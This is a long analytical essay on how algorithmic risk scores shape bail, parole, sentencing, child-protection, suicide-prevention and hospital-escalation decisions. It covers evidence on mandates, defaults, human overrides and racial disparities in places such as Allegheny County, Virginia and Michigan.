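The bail industry would have lost its business in California under the law, and its trade association, the American Bail Coalition, organised a petition that put it to a referendum. The coalition's director had already argued against risk scores in *Detention, Release From Jail, and Computerized Bail Justice in California* (Clayton, 2018). He was writing about an earlier draft of the bill, but most of his objections also apply to the final one. He argued that algorithms hide value judgements behind a scientific appearance, and that bail is a right to be free before trial, "not the right to be labeled as risky". He also pointed out that California's constitution guarantees release on bail except in a few kinds of case, which it defines mainly by the charge rather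 than by a general estimate of risk.

Human Rights Watch and the California branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, joined the bail industry in opposing SB 10. They thought an algorithm should not decide who goes free and that the law did too little about racial bias. The California Peace Officers' Association also opposed it. The state's Democratic Party, Governor Gavin Newsom and a large service workers' union supported it.

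Voters rejected SB 10 by 56 percent to 44 in the November 2020 referendum, Proposition 25. A September 2019 poll had put it ahead by 39 percent to 32, with 29 percent undecided. The law never took effect, so there is no evidence of how its bands would have worked.

The result gives little evidence of what voters thought of binding high scores, because the ballot offered only cash bail or a system of risk scores, and someone who disliked both had to pick one. But it does show a political weakness of the design. The bail industry and the police united against SB 10 because it abolished cash bail, and the bill lost the support of civil rights groups that might otherwise have welcomed the end of cash bail because it relied on an algorithm.

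### REACH VET: a phone call for the top 0.1 percent

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses very high scores to offer people more care. Its suicide-prevention programme, REACH VET, began in 2017. Every month, a statistical model uses health records to estimate each patient's risk of suicide, and the programme flags the 0.1 percent of patients at highest risk at each VA facility.

A coordinator gives each veteran's name to the clinician who treats them. The clinician reviews the veteran's treatment, considers adding to it, and contacts the veteran to ask how they are and discuss what might help. One common addition is a safety plan, a written list of warning signs, ways of coping and people to call. The score makes the review mandatory, but the clinician decides what to offer, and the veteran can decline it.

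Suicide is so rare that nearly everyone on the list is a false positive. Even in this high-risk group, far fewer than 1 in 100 die by suicide in the following month. Confining all of them to hospital would be indefensible, but a phone call and a review of their treatment are easy to justify if they help.

The evidence for review and help is encouraging but incomplete. In a 2021 evaluation of 173,313 veterans in *JAMA Network Open*, McCarthy and colleagues compared changes among veterans above the risk-score cut-off with changes among those just below it, before and after the programme began. Veterans in the programme kept more outpatient appointments, were more likely to have a new safety plan, and had fewer psychiatric admissions and about 5 percent fewer documented suicide attempts. The evaluation found no effect on deaths.

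Deaths are rare, so the study could have missed a modest effect on them. It was also not randomised, so other differences between the groups could explain some of the reduction in attempts.

REACH VET sets its cut-off by rank within each facility, so two veterans with the same risk may get different treatment because one attends a facility with sicker patients. That would be a serious flaw in a mandate to detain people. For outreach, ranking has a practical advantage because it gives each facility a caseload in proportion to its size, and a veteran who misses the cut-off keeps their ordinary care.

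### NEWS2: who must come to the bedside

Hospitals in England use NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score, to notice when a patient is getting worse. The Royal College of Physicians published NEWS2 in 2017. Staff measure breathing rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and alertness, and score each from 0 to 3 depending on how abnormal it is. A patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more points, so the maximum is 20.

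| Score | How often staff repeat the measurements | Who responds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least every 12 hours | Routine care |
| 1–4 | At least every 4 to 6 hours | A nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to call for more help |
| 3 on any single measure | At least hourly | The nurse informs the medical team, which reviews the patient |
| 5–6 | At least hourly | A clinician trained in acute illness assesses the patient urgently |
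| 7 or more | Continuously | A team with critical-care skills carries out an emergency assessment |

NEWS2 requires clinicians with more expertise as the score rises, whereas the Handoff Tree leaves a case to the judge when the algorithm is uncertain. Bringing in more expertise at high scores makes sense because the score does not identify the right treatment. A patient with 8 points might have an infection, a blood clot or internal bleeding, and a clinician has to find out which.

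The original version of the score, which uses nearly the same measurements, predicts deterioration well. Smith and colleagues (2013, *Resuscitation*) tested it on 198,755 sets of measurements from 35,585 hospital admissions. A patient who died within 24 hours had a higher score than one who did not about 89 percent of the time.

It is harder to show that mandatory escalation saves lives. The MERIT trial, published in *The Lancet* in 2005, randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals to carry on as before or to introduce emergency teams, which staff were to call when a patient met set warning criteria. The criteria were simpler than NEWS2, so the trial tests mandatory escalation in general, not NEWS2 itself. Hospitals with the teams made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the others. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned moves to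 intensive care was 5.3 per 1,000 with the teams and 5.9 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Staff often failed to call the team when a patient met the criteria, which may partly explain the weak result.

### What a false positive loses

| Policy | What a high score requires | What a false positive loses | Whether the person can change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana's parole rule | No parole, from moderate risk upwards | Possibly years of freedom | Hardly at all, because most factors are fixed |
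| California's SB 10 (never in force) | Jail until arraignment | Up to several days of freedom, and longer if the judge then orders detention | Not the score, but a judge soon makes a new decision |
| REACH VET | A clinician's review and an offer of help | Some time and perhaps some distress | The veteran can decline, and the VA recalculates the score every month |
| NEWS2 | Closer monitoring and an expert assessment | Sleep, privacy and perhaps some unneeded tests | The score falls when the measurements improve |

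The cost of a mistake affects how high the cut-off should be. Let *c* be the cost of reviewing one person's case, including any distress, and *s* the share of failures that a review prevents. As before, *r* is the person's risk and *R* is the loss from a failure. A review is worthwhile when

r > c/(sR)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a suicide is 5,000 times as bad as the burden of a review and that reviews prevent 5 percent of suicides. Reviews would be worthwhile for anyone with a risk above 0.4 percent. Detaining everyone at that risk would be justified only if a suicide were at least about 250 times as bad as a needless detention, even if detention always worked.

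If reviews prevent nothing, *s* in the formula is zero, and no level of risk justifies them, however few resources they take. A review needs to lead to something useful, such as treatment, closer monitoring or a real chance of a different decision. There is some evidence that REACH VET reduces suicide attempts, but none that it reduces deaths. Too many false alarms can also lower *s*, because staff may stop responding to them.

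Reviews can also do harm. Allegheny County's top hotline scores trigger an investigation, which can frighten a family that has done nothing wrong. A designer should therefore consider how the review affects the person, as well as the staff time it takes.

Unlike review, refusal physically prevents some failures. A prisoner who stays in prison cannot commit a crime in the community, but counselling may not change the behaviour of one who is released. This matters most when the possible harm is severe and nothing milder would reduce it. However, it is a stronger argument for refusing a few people at very high risk than for refusing everyone above low risk, and it is weaker when the person will soon leave prison anyway.

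Fixed factors also matter more when a score is used to refuse someone than when it is used to help him. If an early first arrest predicts reoffending, it is a sensible reason to offer someone job training, even though he cannot change it. But if it is used to deny him a hearing, nothing he does in the next ten years will count. ProPublica also reports a concern that TIGER's factors are biased, because heavier policing gives Black people more drug convictions and poorer people have had fewer chances to work. These biases would have steered extra help towards both groups when the score assigned programmes, but under the parole rule they keep more people from these groups in prison.

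Opponents of Louisiana's law also expect it to increase prison violence by giving inmates less reason to behave well, though nobody has yet measured the effect. The law keeps some incentives, since prisoners rated low-risk still need a clean record for parole and others can earn good time.

Louisiana could restore discretion and still use the score. Before 2024, a moderate rating meant that a prisoner needed three votes instead of two, so the board had to be more certain before releasing a higher-risk prisoner. The state could go back to that rule and use TIGER years earlier in the sentence, as its creators intended, to decide who gets treatment and training first. By the time of the hearing, the board would have evidence of how each person had responded.

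## Overrides: who may depart from the rule, and how

Louisiana's parole board cannot release a prisoner whom TIGER rates above low risk, whatever it learns about him. Kentucky's judges could escape the 2011 presumption by saying "flight risk" over the phone. A designer who wants something between the two has five choices to make:

1. Who may override: the official handling the case, a supervisor or someone outside the agency.
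2. In which direction: towards leniency, towards severity or both.
3. For what reasons: any reason, a written one or one from a fixed list.
4. Whether a second person must approve the override before it takes effect.
5. Whether anyone reviews overrides afterwards, for example when one official departs from the rule unusually often.

### Allegheny County's hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a default with overrides since August 2016. When someone reports a concern about a child, a call screener recommends whether to send an investigator to the home, and a supervisor reviews the recommendation. State law requires an investigation if the report alleges abuse as defined by statute. Screeners have discretion over other reports, most of which concern neglect.

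The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) estimates the chance that a court will remove a child from home within two years if the county investigates. It uses county records on everyone named in the report, including earlier reports, court cases and time in jail, but does not use race. Each child gets a score from 1 to 20, and the county uses the highest score in the household. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* states that the tool's purpose is to "support, not replace, professional judgment".

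In a 2024 summary of research, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services sets out the current bands.

| Report | What the screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 18–20, with at least one child under 16 | "High-risk protocol", without the number | Investigate |
| Score of 1–12, with all children aged 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol", without the number | Do not investigate |
| Any other report | The number | None |

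The defaults depend on the children's ages as well as the family's score. If a family with a five-year-old scores 8, the screener sees the score and decides freely, because the child is too young for the low-risk default. A family whose only child is 17 can score 19 without triggering the high-risk default.

Supervisors may override either default. Turning away a high-risk report requires a supervisor's explicit approval, but investigating a low-risk one does not, so the low-band default is close to a recommendation. This difference makes sense if the county considers a missed case of maltreatment much worse than a needless investigation.

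Hiding the number ensures that staff treat an 18 and a 20 alike. But it also keeps supervisors from seeing when a family is just above the cut-off, where an override is most likely to be right.

At first, supervisors overrode about a quarter of the investigations the county then called mandatory. Before the tool existed, screeners had turned away one in four of the highest-risk reports. The two figures may be based on different definitions of high risk, but their closeness suggests that the default was initially less binding than "mandatory" implies.

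Interviews with the screeners, which Kawakami and colleagues published in 2022, suggest two reasons overrides may go wrong. Some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. They also did not know which facts went into the score or how much each counted, and some reran the tool with slightly different data to find out. A screener who doesn't know that the score already includes a father's time in jail may count it twice.

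### The racial gap in investigations

About half of the reports to Allegheny's hotline involve a Black child, in a county where 13.5 percent of residents are Black. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) measured whether the tool widened or narrowed the difference in how the county treated Black and white families after a report. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract to the county and still work with the county on other projects.

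The study covers 79,725 reports from January 2010 to September 2019 that screeners were free to turn away. It compares reports involving a Black child with those involving only white children, before and after August 2016. If nothing else changed the gap between the two groups at that time, the change in the gap is the tool's effect.

| Gap between Black and white families in the rate of investigation | Before the tool | Fall, in percentage points |
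|---|---|---|
| All reports | 10.9 points | 3.3 |
| Reports with the same score and similar circumstances | 6.4 points | 3.1 |
| Reports with scores of 18–20 | 9.2 points | 6.0 |

Most of the improvement was in the top band, where the default applied. The published figures imply a 65 percent reduction there. An earlier version of the study, which the county's 2024 summary cites, put it at 83 percent.

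The gap across all reports fell sharply in the first year and then rebounded, but the fall among high-risk reports lasted until the study ended, about three years after the tool was introduced. Kentucky's presumption, by contrast, had lost more than half of its effect within five years. The supervisor's signature is a plausible explanation for why Allegheny's rule lasted, but the comparison can't prove it because it covers only two cases, with different officials and follow-up periods.

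The default narrowed the gap at least partly by leading the county to investigate more white families. Investigations of high-risk reports rose overall. In some cases, screeners turned away a report and a child then entered foster care within six months. The share of reports with this outcome fell by 22 percent among white families (from 1.5 to 1.2 percent) and by 11 percent among Black families (from 3.0 to 2.7 percent).

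Whether families were better off depends on how an investigation affects them. In the top band, more investigations ended without a child entering foster care, but fewer ended with no substantiated allegation. Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that the tool probably improved welfare for both groups, because missing severe maltreatment does so much harm. Someone who considers the investigation itself a serious harm could accept these figures and still object to the default.

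Screeners' racial gaps also became more alike. Among the 29 screeners who handled at least 20 reports in both periods, the variance of these gaps was nearly five times as large before the tool as after it. Some of the variance is due to chance, because 20 reports are too few to measure one screener's gap well.

The developers' involvement is a reason for caution, but other work supports the main result. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, whom the county hired to evaluate the tool independently, found that the racial gap in investigations fell by 32 percent. A randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, found an effect in the same direction.

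There is much less evidence about the low band. The county had no low-risk default until November 2018, and the first version applied to only about 4 percent of reports. The current cut-offs date from October 2019, just after the study's data end.

### Mistakes that staff corrected

Some of the best evidence for allowing overrides comes from a software fault that gave screeners some wrong scores during the AFST's first year. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) compared the screeners' decisions with the scores they saw and with the scores the tool should have shown. The decisions matched the correct scores more closely, although the screeners had not seen them.

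Screeners had the caller's account and could look up many of the records the tool used, so they could notice when a score did not fit the family. A judge who knows the file can do the same, as the trial judge in the Mercedes case did when he rejected the "pending charge" entry.

The fault was only a mild test of whether staff would catch errors, however. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that it affected a small fraction of scores and that the wrong score was generally close to the right one. The study shows that staff did not follow the tool blindly, but not how often they would catch a large error. Staff may also find it harder to notice a wrong score when the screen shows only "High-risk protocol".

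Cheng and colleagues make a different case for human discretion in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). They compared the decisions that Allegheny's staff made with those the AFST would have produced alone. The investigation rate for Black children would have been 20 percentage points higher than for white children under the tool alone, but was 9 points higher under the staff's decisions.

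Rittenhouse and colleagues call this comparison "purely theoretical" because the county never designed the tool to work without people. That is a fair defence of the county, but someone deciding whether to turn a default into a mandate needs to know what would happen without overrides. Any answer will be hypothetical until an agency tries a mandate.

The two studies are compatible because they make different comparisons. Rittenhouse and colleagues compare staff who had the tool with staff who did not, while Cheng and colleagues compare staff who had the tool with the tool alone. If both are right, staff using the tool produced a smaller racial gap than either staff or the tool would have produced alone. In Cheng and colleagues' tool-only scenario, the score decides every case, including those in the middle band, so their comparison cannot show what would happen if the county abolished overrides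 only for scores of 18 to 20.

### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

The strongest evidence against overrides comes from a large mid-Atlantic US city that was one of the first places to introduce a pretrial risk score. Its algorithm recommends release or detention, and judges often override both kinds of recommendation. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested whether those overrides made decisions more accurate.

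A judge may override the algorithm because she wants to release more people than it does, or because she thinks it has misjudged a particular defendant. To isolate the second reason, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 14 of them fail, meaning they miss court or are arrested again. If the algorithm had released the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores, 12 would have failed. Both release 80 people, so the judge's two extra failures come from choosing the wrong people.

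The researchers used the near-random assignment of judges, as Rambachan did in New York, to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. Several estimation methods gave similar results.

On average, overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. About 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent would have had less misconduct if they had chosen their overrides at random. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only new violent crimes, so the judges were not trading one kind of misconduct for another.

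The remaining 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. They were similar to the other judges in experience, political affiliation, demographics and leniency, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the less accurate judges, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper.

The more accurate judges differed from the less accurate ones in how they used private information. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They also relied more on money bail, while the more accurate judges more often ordered treatment for addiction or counselling for mental health problems. In a survey about setting money bail, the less accurate judges attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the more accurate judges attached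 more importance to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

The less accurate judges also overreacted to other defendants' cases. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release, they detained more low-risk defendants, and their accuracy did not improve. A rule for the low band could guard against this by requiring the judge to name a fact about the current defendant that the score omits. "Flight risk" would not meet that requirement, because it only restates what the score predicts.

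These results support binding most judges, provided that the cut-off releases as many people as the judges would have, but they also show that a mandate would lose some good decisions. An agency could in principle let only its most accurate judges override the score. It would need years of outcomes for each judge to identify them, because it couldn't select them by experience or by how often they disagree with the score. A defendant's chance of an exception would then depend on which judge heard the case. Angelova and colleagues suggest training judges to focus on the most useful facts, such as a defendant's finances, but did not test whether this works.

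### Parole officers in Georgia

Overrides look better in a study of parole supervision in Georgia. There, a score of 1 to 5 leads to standard supervision, 6 to 8 to high supervision, and 9 or 10 to specialised supervision, but parole officers may choose a stricter or more lenient level. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied people released on parole between 2013 and 2015, using what they describe as random assignment of officers to parolees. Powell works for the state department that supervises parole.

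Among 8,352 people with scores close to a cut-off, officers chose a stricter level for 15 percent and a more lenient one for 11 percent. The stricter overrides reduced new arrests, and the lenient ones had no significant effect.

An override in Georgia changes the supervision a person gets, and closer supervision might have reduced arrests even if officers had picked people at random. The first result therefore does not show that officers knew whom to watch. The result for lenient overrides is more useful to a designer, because it suggests that officers could relax supervision for some people without more crime. However, the lack of a statistically significant increase does not rule out a modest one.

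Stricter overrides also fell more heavily on Black parolees, who made up 65 percent of the people given them but 57 percent of those whose officers followed the score. These figures are unadjusted, and the people given stricter overrides also had more arrests for violence. An agency that monitors only its total override rate would not notice such a difference.

### Immigration detention: overriding in one direction

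US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) can choose whether to detain many of the people it is trying to deport. By 2013 it was using software called the Risk Classification Assessment across the country to rate each person's danger to the public and risk of absconding. The software could recommend detention or release, or leave the choice to a supervisor. Officers could disagree with its recommendation, but a supervisor then decided.

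They overrode recommendations to release far more often than recommendations to detain. This matters even if each override seems reasonable. Suppose the software recommends release for 500 people and detention for another 500, and officers override 30 percent of the first group and 2 percent of the second. They detain 150 people it would have released and release 10 it would have detained, so 640 people are in detention instead of 500. (These numbers are invented.)

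In 2017, ICE changed the software so that it could no longer recommend release, as Reuters reported the following year. It could still recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. Records from *Velesaca v. Decker*, a lawsuit against ICE's New York office, show that between 2013 and June 2017 the office released about 47 percent of the people the software rated low risk. From then until September 2019, it released about 3 percent. A change in enforcement policy under a new president probably explains much of that drop, so the software change may not have caused it.

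Frequent overrides can be a sign that a score is wrong, and an agency should investigate them. But if the agency rewrites its recommendations to match what its officials already do, the overrides will disappear without any decision improving. A falling override rate is therefore poor evidence that a policy is working. Officials may have come to trust the rule, disagreeing may have become too much trouble, or the agency may have changed the rule to fit their practice.

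A designer can prevent one-directional overriding by setting different conditions for each direction. In a low band meant to keep people out of detention, an officer could release someone without approval but would need a supervisor's signature to detain them. However, ICE's supervisors did not prevent one-directional overriding. A second signature helps only if the supervisor does not share the officer's inclination.

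### Reviewing overrides by their results

An agency can count overrides or check how they turned out. Counting takes little effort, and a count by direction would have exposed the pattern in immigration detention. But counts are a poor measure of accuracy. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, a review of every judge with a high override rate would have flagged both good and bad judges.

When an override releases someone, we can observe whether that person fails. Suppose a high band contains 200 people with a 60 percent risk of failing, and supervisors override the default to release 40 of them. If 24 of the 40 fail, the supervisors have chosen no better than chance. If only 12 fail, they have found people with half the band's risk. If a failure and a needless detention are equally bad, the releases were worthwhile on average only in the second case.

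Overrides towards detention leave no such record, so an agency should require more justification for them at the time.

Officials also need to learn how their decisions turned out. Allegheny's screeners normally don't learn what happened to the families they investigated or turned away. The rare exceptions are deaths and near-deaths, after which staff may learn that they wrongly turned away a report. Hearing only about this type of mistake would tend to make them investigate more.

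Reviewing individuals also does little if nearly everyone departs from the rule. The median Kentucky judge overruled the 2011 presumption about two-thirds of the time. In that situation the legislature has to make departures harder or move the cut-off, because reviewing only the judges with the highest rates would leave most of the disagreement with the rule unaddressed.

### Prison security levels and Michigan's pilot

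Prisons use scores to decide how closely to guard each prisoner, and several states publish rules for departing from the result. The Georgia Department of Corrections' *Security Classification* (2023) requires a warden or deputy who disagrees with the computed level to submit a request, choose from a list of acceptable reasons and add comments. The system also limits the number of requests. The Oklahoma Department of Corrections (2025) lets the head of a prison recommend a higher or lower level if the prisoner meets set criteria.

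The Montana Department of Corrections requires every facility to allow overrides, because no classification system predicts perfectly. It also requires staff to monitor overrides for abuse, because "no judgment is infallible". The Utah Department of Corrections' *Inmate Classification* (2026) has separate procedures for overrides and for challenges to a prisoner's custody level. The challenge procedure matters because a prisoner may know of an error that no official has a reason to look for.

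A fixed list of permitted reasons makes it harder to override for irrelevant ones, but it may omit the unusual fact that would justify an override. A limit on requests encourages staff to save them for clear cases, but it could leave a deserving prisoner without one. None of these documents is evidence that the rules work as intended.

Michigan began testing a new classification tool at selected men's prisons on December 1, 2026. The state corrections department developed it with Recidiviz, a nonprofit technology organisation. In its announcement, reproduced in WHMI's *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*, the department says the system should predict future violence about 30 percent more accurately. Daily Press' *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence* (2026) describes the goal as a 30 percent reduction in the risk of violence.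 That is a much stronger claim, because better predictions reduce violence only if the prison uses them well.

Recidiviz says that the tool does not use AI to classify prisoners, and Knutsson (2026), in *Is AI deciding who's dangerous in Michigan prisons?*, describes it as a rules-based algorithm. A prisoner can learn little from this about how much authority the result has, because whether a result is binding or advisory does not depend on how complex the tool is.

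In its announcement, the department does not say whether staff can override the new classifications, as Cartwright (2026) points out in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*. It also does not explain how it calculated the 30 percent or which facts the tool uses. The Michigan Administrative Code's *Security classification*, as of September 2024, defines a classification as a determination based on the experience of correctional administrators. That wording fits an advisory score or a default better than a mandate, but it predates the pilot and does not settle how staff must use the new tool.

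The answer matters to prisoners because a higher level means less freedom of movement and may mean less access to job training and higher education. Hakim Crampton of Citizens for Prison Reform, an advocacy group, told the Daily Press about a man who was refused parole because the prison had classified him as a gang member. When officials reviewed his case, they found he had not been involved with the gang for years and removed the label. He then joined a programme and was later released.

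With Michigan's tool, the department plans to review classifications continually, using real-time data, whereas a bail decision is made once. If a warden overrides a high score because the data wrongly link a prisoner to a gang, the next update could restore that score. The rules therefore need to specify how long an override lasts and who corrects the underlying record.

The pilot is meant to establish how well the tool performs before the department considers using it more widely. The department would therefore have to record the tool's original classification, any override and the reason for it. If it records only the final security level, it will not be able to tell whether a change in violence came from the tool or from staff overrides.

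## What people do in the middle band

A banded policy attaches no action to scores in the middle band, so officials handling those cases have nothing to override. The designer still has to decide whether to show them the number, a label such as "moderate", or nothing, and four agencies have each made a different choice.

| Place and decision | What officials see for a middling score | What they see for an extreme score |
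|---|---|---|
| Virginia, sentencing for drug offences, theft and fraud | An unticked box, with the number on a later page | Low: a ticked box that recommends a lighter punishment. High: an unticked box |
| Pennsylvania, sentencing | "NA" | "Additional Information", whether the risk is low or high |
| Allegheny County, child-protection hotline | The number | A label without the number, plus a default, if the children's ages also qualify |
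| Larimer County, Colorado, child protection | The number | The number, with no default |

### Virginia's tick box

Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free prison space, the legislature wanted to divert the 25 percent of drug and property offenders who posed the lowest risk. The state's sentencing commission built a points score that predicts whether someone will be convicted of another felony within three years. Courts statewide have used a version of it since July 2002. The score covers only people who have no violent convictions and whose recommended sentence under the sentencing guidelines is jail or prison.

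If the score is below a cut-off, the judge sees a tick on the cover sheet next to "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which can mean probation or a short jail term instead of prison. Everyone above the cut-off gets an unticked box, whether their score is middling or very high. The score itself is on a later page, but it only ranks people and gives no probability. Judges may ignore the tick without giving a reason.

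*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people just below the cut-off with people just above it, whose risk was almost the same. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The recommendation for diversion therefore affected sentencing, although judges diverted fewer than half of the people who received one.

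Across all eligible cases, harsher punishment of high scorers offset the leniency towards low scorers. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) compares eligible with ineligible felony cases before and after July 2002. After the tool was introduced, incarceration rose by 1 percentage point, sentences by about 4 percent and reconvictions by 0.8 points, but none of these changes is statistically significant. There was no sign that Virginia's shift in punishment from low scorers to high scorers reduced crime.

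One reason may be that the score predicted reconviction poorly. Given one person who was convicted again and one who was not, it ranked the first as riskier only 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A machine-learning model that used many more facts was right 59 percent of the time. The eligible defendants were all non-violent offenders facing similar charges, which makes them hard to tell apart. The score also combined facts that judges could mostly see for themselves, such as age and past convictions.

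Another reason is that judges had goals besides minimizing risk. Young people reoffend more, so they get higher scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. Among defendants with the same score, guideline recommendation and judge, young people got sentences about 23 percent shorter. The tool still raised their chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 percentage points. The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), estimates that strict compliance would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences.

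A legislature that agrees with the judges about youth could set a separate cut-off for defendants under 23. That would give all of them the same allowance, whereas under discretion the allowance depends on which judge hears the case.

The same comparison shows that Black defendants got sentences about 12 percent longer than other defendants with the same score, recommendation and judge. This does not prove bias, because the judges knew facts that the data omit, but it is hard to reconcile with the hope that a shared score would lead to equal treatment. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed the racial gap statewide, but the gap grew in the courts that responded most to the tick. Black defendants in those courts had higher scores on average, and judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

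These results reflect plea bargaining as well as judges' decisions. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, and prosecutors could see the score while they negotiated. A rule that requires judges to explain their departures would not apply to a prosecutor who negotiates a plea deal to avoid the score's effect.

### What an empty box tells a judge

Virginia has a second tool, for people convicted of sex offences, which can only make sentences longer. Higher scores raise the top of the recommended range by 50, 100 or 300 percent, and lower scores leave it unchanged. People just above a cut-off received sentences 34 percent longer than people just below it. Yet after Virginia introduced the tool, incarceration rates and sentence lengths for rape fell overall.

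Judges most likely read three empty boxes as reassurance. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political protection, because they could place some of the blame on the score if the person reoffended. Judges may also have concluded that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought. The study cannot separate these two explanations.

An agency with a banded policy therefore cannot fully hide the score in the middle band. If staff release everyone below one cut-off and detain everyone above another, a judge who receives a case knows that its score lies between the two, even if the agency withholds the exact number.

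### Differences between judges and between courts

In the year to June 2016, Virginia's judges gave an alternative punishment to 42 percent of the people with low scores and to 23 percent of those above the cut-off. About 40 percent of the alternatives therefore went to people whom the tool had not recommended. (This leaves out cases with no recorded score.)

Some judges diverted 7 percent of their low-scoring defendants and others 85 percent. Each judge had only about 21 such defendants on average, so chance alone would spread the results from roughly 15 to 70 percent even if every judge had the same underlying rate. The differences between the state's 31 judicial circuits are better evidence that underlying rates vary. With about 110 low-scoring defendants in each circuit, chance would produce a range of roughly 32 to 52 percent, and the actual range was 22 to 67.

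Part of that variation comes from which alternatives are available locally. Circuits with more mental health and addiction treatment used alternatives more often. In the winter of 2017–18, 85 of Virginia's 161 circuit judges replied to a postal survey. Seven in ten of them rated their local alternatives as less than adequate, and three-quarters said that more programmes would change how they sentenced. A judge in a county with no treatment places may send a low-risk person to jail without disputing the score, and changing the cover sheet would not help.

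The judges also differed in how much weight they gave the tool. Eight in ten agreed that the risk of a new crime should affect these sentences, but only about half always or almost always considered the tool's result. A third relied mainly on their own experience. One sceptic compared the worksheets to fortune-telling.

The survey's next question was about making the recommendation a presumption, which would require judges to give a written reason for refusing to divert a low-risk person. Six in ten judges thought this would lead to more diversion, but two-thirds opposed it, some because of the extra paperwork. Kentucky's experience suggests that it would do so only if judges had to give more than a few stock words as a reason.

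Judges probably lost little by ignoring the version of the score used from 2002 to 2013, since it predicted so little. When the commission revalidated the tool in 2012, it reported a much wider gap, with reconviction rates of 12 percent for low-risk drug offenders and 44 percent for the rest. If that gap persisted in later cases, judges who jailed low scorers in 2016 were ignoring useful information.

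### When judges cite a score and when they set it aside

Sentencing records don't show how judges think about a score during a hearing. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large American courts about bail hearings, which most often lasted about five minutes. All four courts gave judges an advisory score.

A judge whom Esthappan calls Williams found scores most useful when they were "either really high or really low". From a middling score, she learned only that the person was where she would expect most people to be. Another judge, Brown, said he normally looks for the reasons behind a high score, but on a rushed day he opens the file and goes straight to the number.

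Judges set the score aside when it clashed with their view of the charge. Judge Garcia described a 62-year-old who was caught with a tenth of a gram of crack and had a high score because of a long record. She rejected the recommendation for strict conditions. Months later, Esthappan watched her detain a man despite his low score because he had carried a gun with an extended magazine.

The gun is private information because the score did not include weapons, but the gun may or may not predict what the man would have done if released. The first case is less clear because all four courts' tools already counted age and criminal record. A judge who discounts an old man's high score may be correcting the tool's weights or counting his age twice, and she would need to know the formula to tell which.

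Public scrutiny affected both responses. Judges in one county spoke of a "newspaper rule", meaning they did not want to read about today's decision in tomorrow's paper. Judges in two of the four courts also had to stand for re-election. This pressure pushed judges towards detention, as it may for Kentucky's elected judges. In court, judges often began by saying that a validated tool guided their decisions. When they departed from the score, they began with "despite the score" and gave a brief reason.

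Esthappan concludes that judges cited scores selectively and that this helped them to justify harsh decisions. But in one interview, Judge Hall admitted to citing a good score to justify releasing someone whom the victim wanted in jail, which fits Albright's blame explanation. Interviews cannot establish which use is more common, and Esthappan did not measure outcomes. If judges are protected by a favourable score when they are lenient, they get little protection from a middling one, so fear of headlines may influence them most in the middle band, where the policy gives them the most freedom.

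### Pennsylvania's "NA"

Pennsylvania's sentencing tool shows judges almost nothing. A 2010 law required the state's sentencing commission to adopt a risk tool, and the Commission published five proposals before settling on one in 2019. Early versions showed the judge the person's score and how it compared with other people's. Critics at public hearings called the tool racist, and *Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing* (Goldrosen and Strange, 2025) also describes objections about gender and due process. The Commission removed the most disputed parts one at a time in response.

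The final version scores people from 0 to 18 and flags only those with unusually low or unusually high risk. According to the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument recommendation*, both groups get the notation "Additional Information Recommended", and the judge does not learn which group the person is in. People with typical risk get "NA". The Commission hoped that judges would respond to the flag by ordering a pre-sentence report, a probation officer's account of the person's background, and would use it to find people suited to a sentence other than prison.

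Judges almost entirely ignored the flag. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) approached 86 judges and interviewed 15, in five counties. Only two regularly looked at the flag, and neither could recall it ever changing their mind about ordering a report. The Commission's own data showed no change in how often judges ordered one. The judges who agreed to talk were probably more interested in such tools than the rest.

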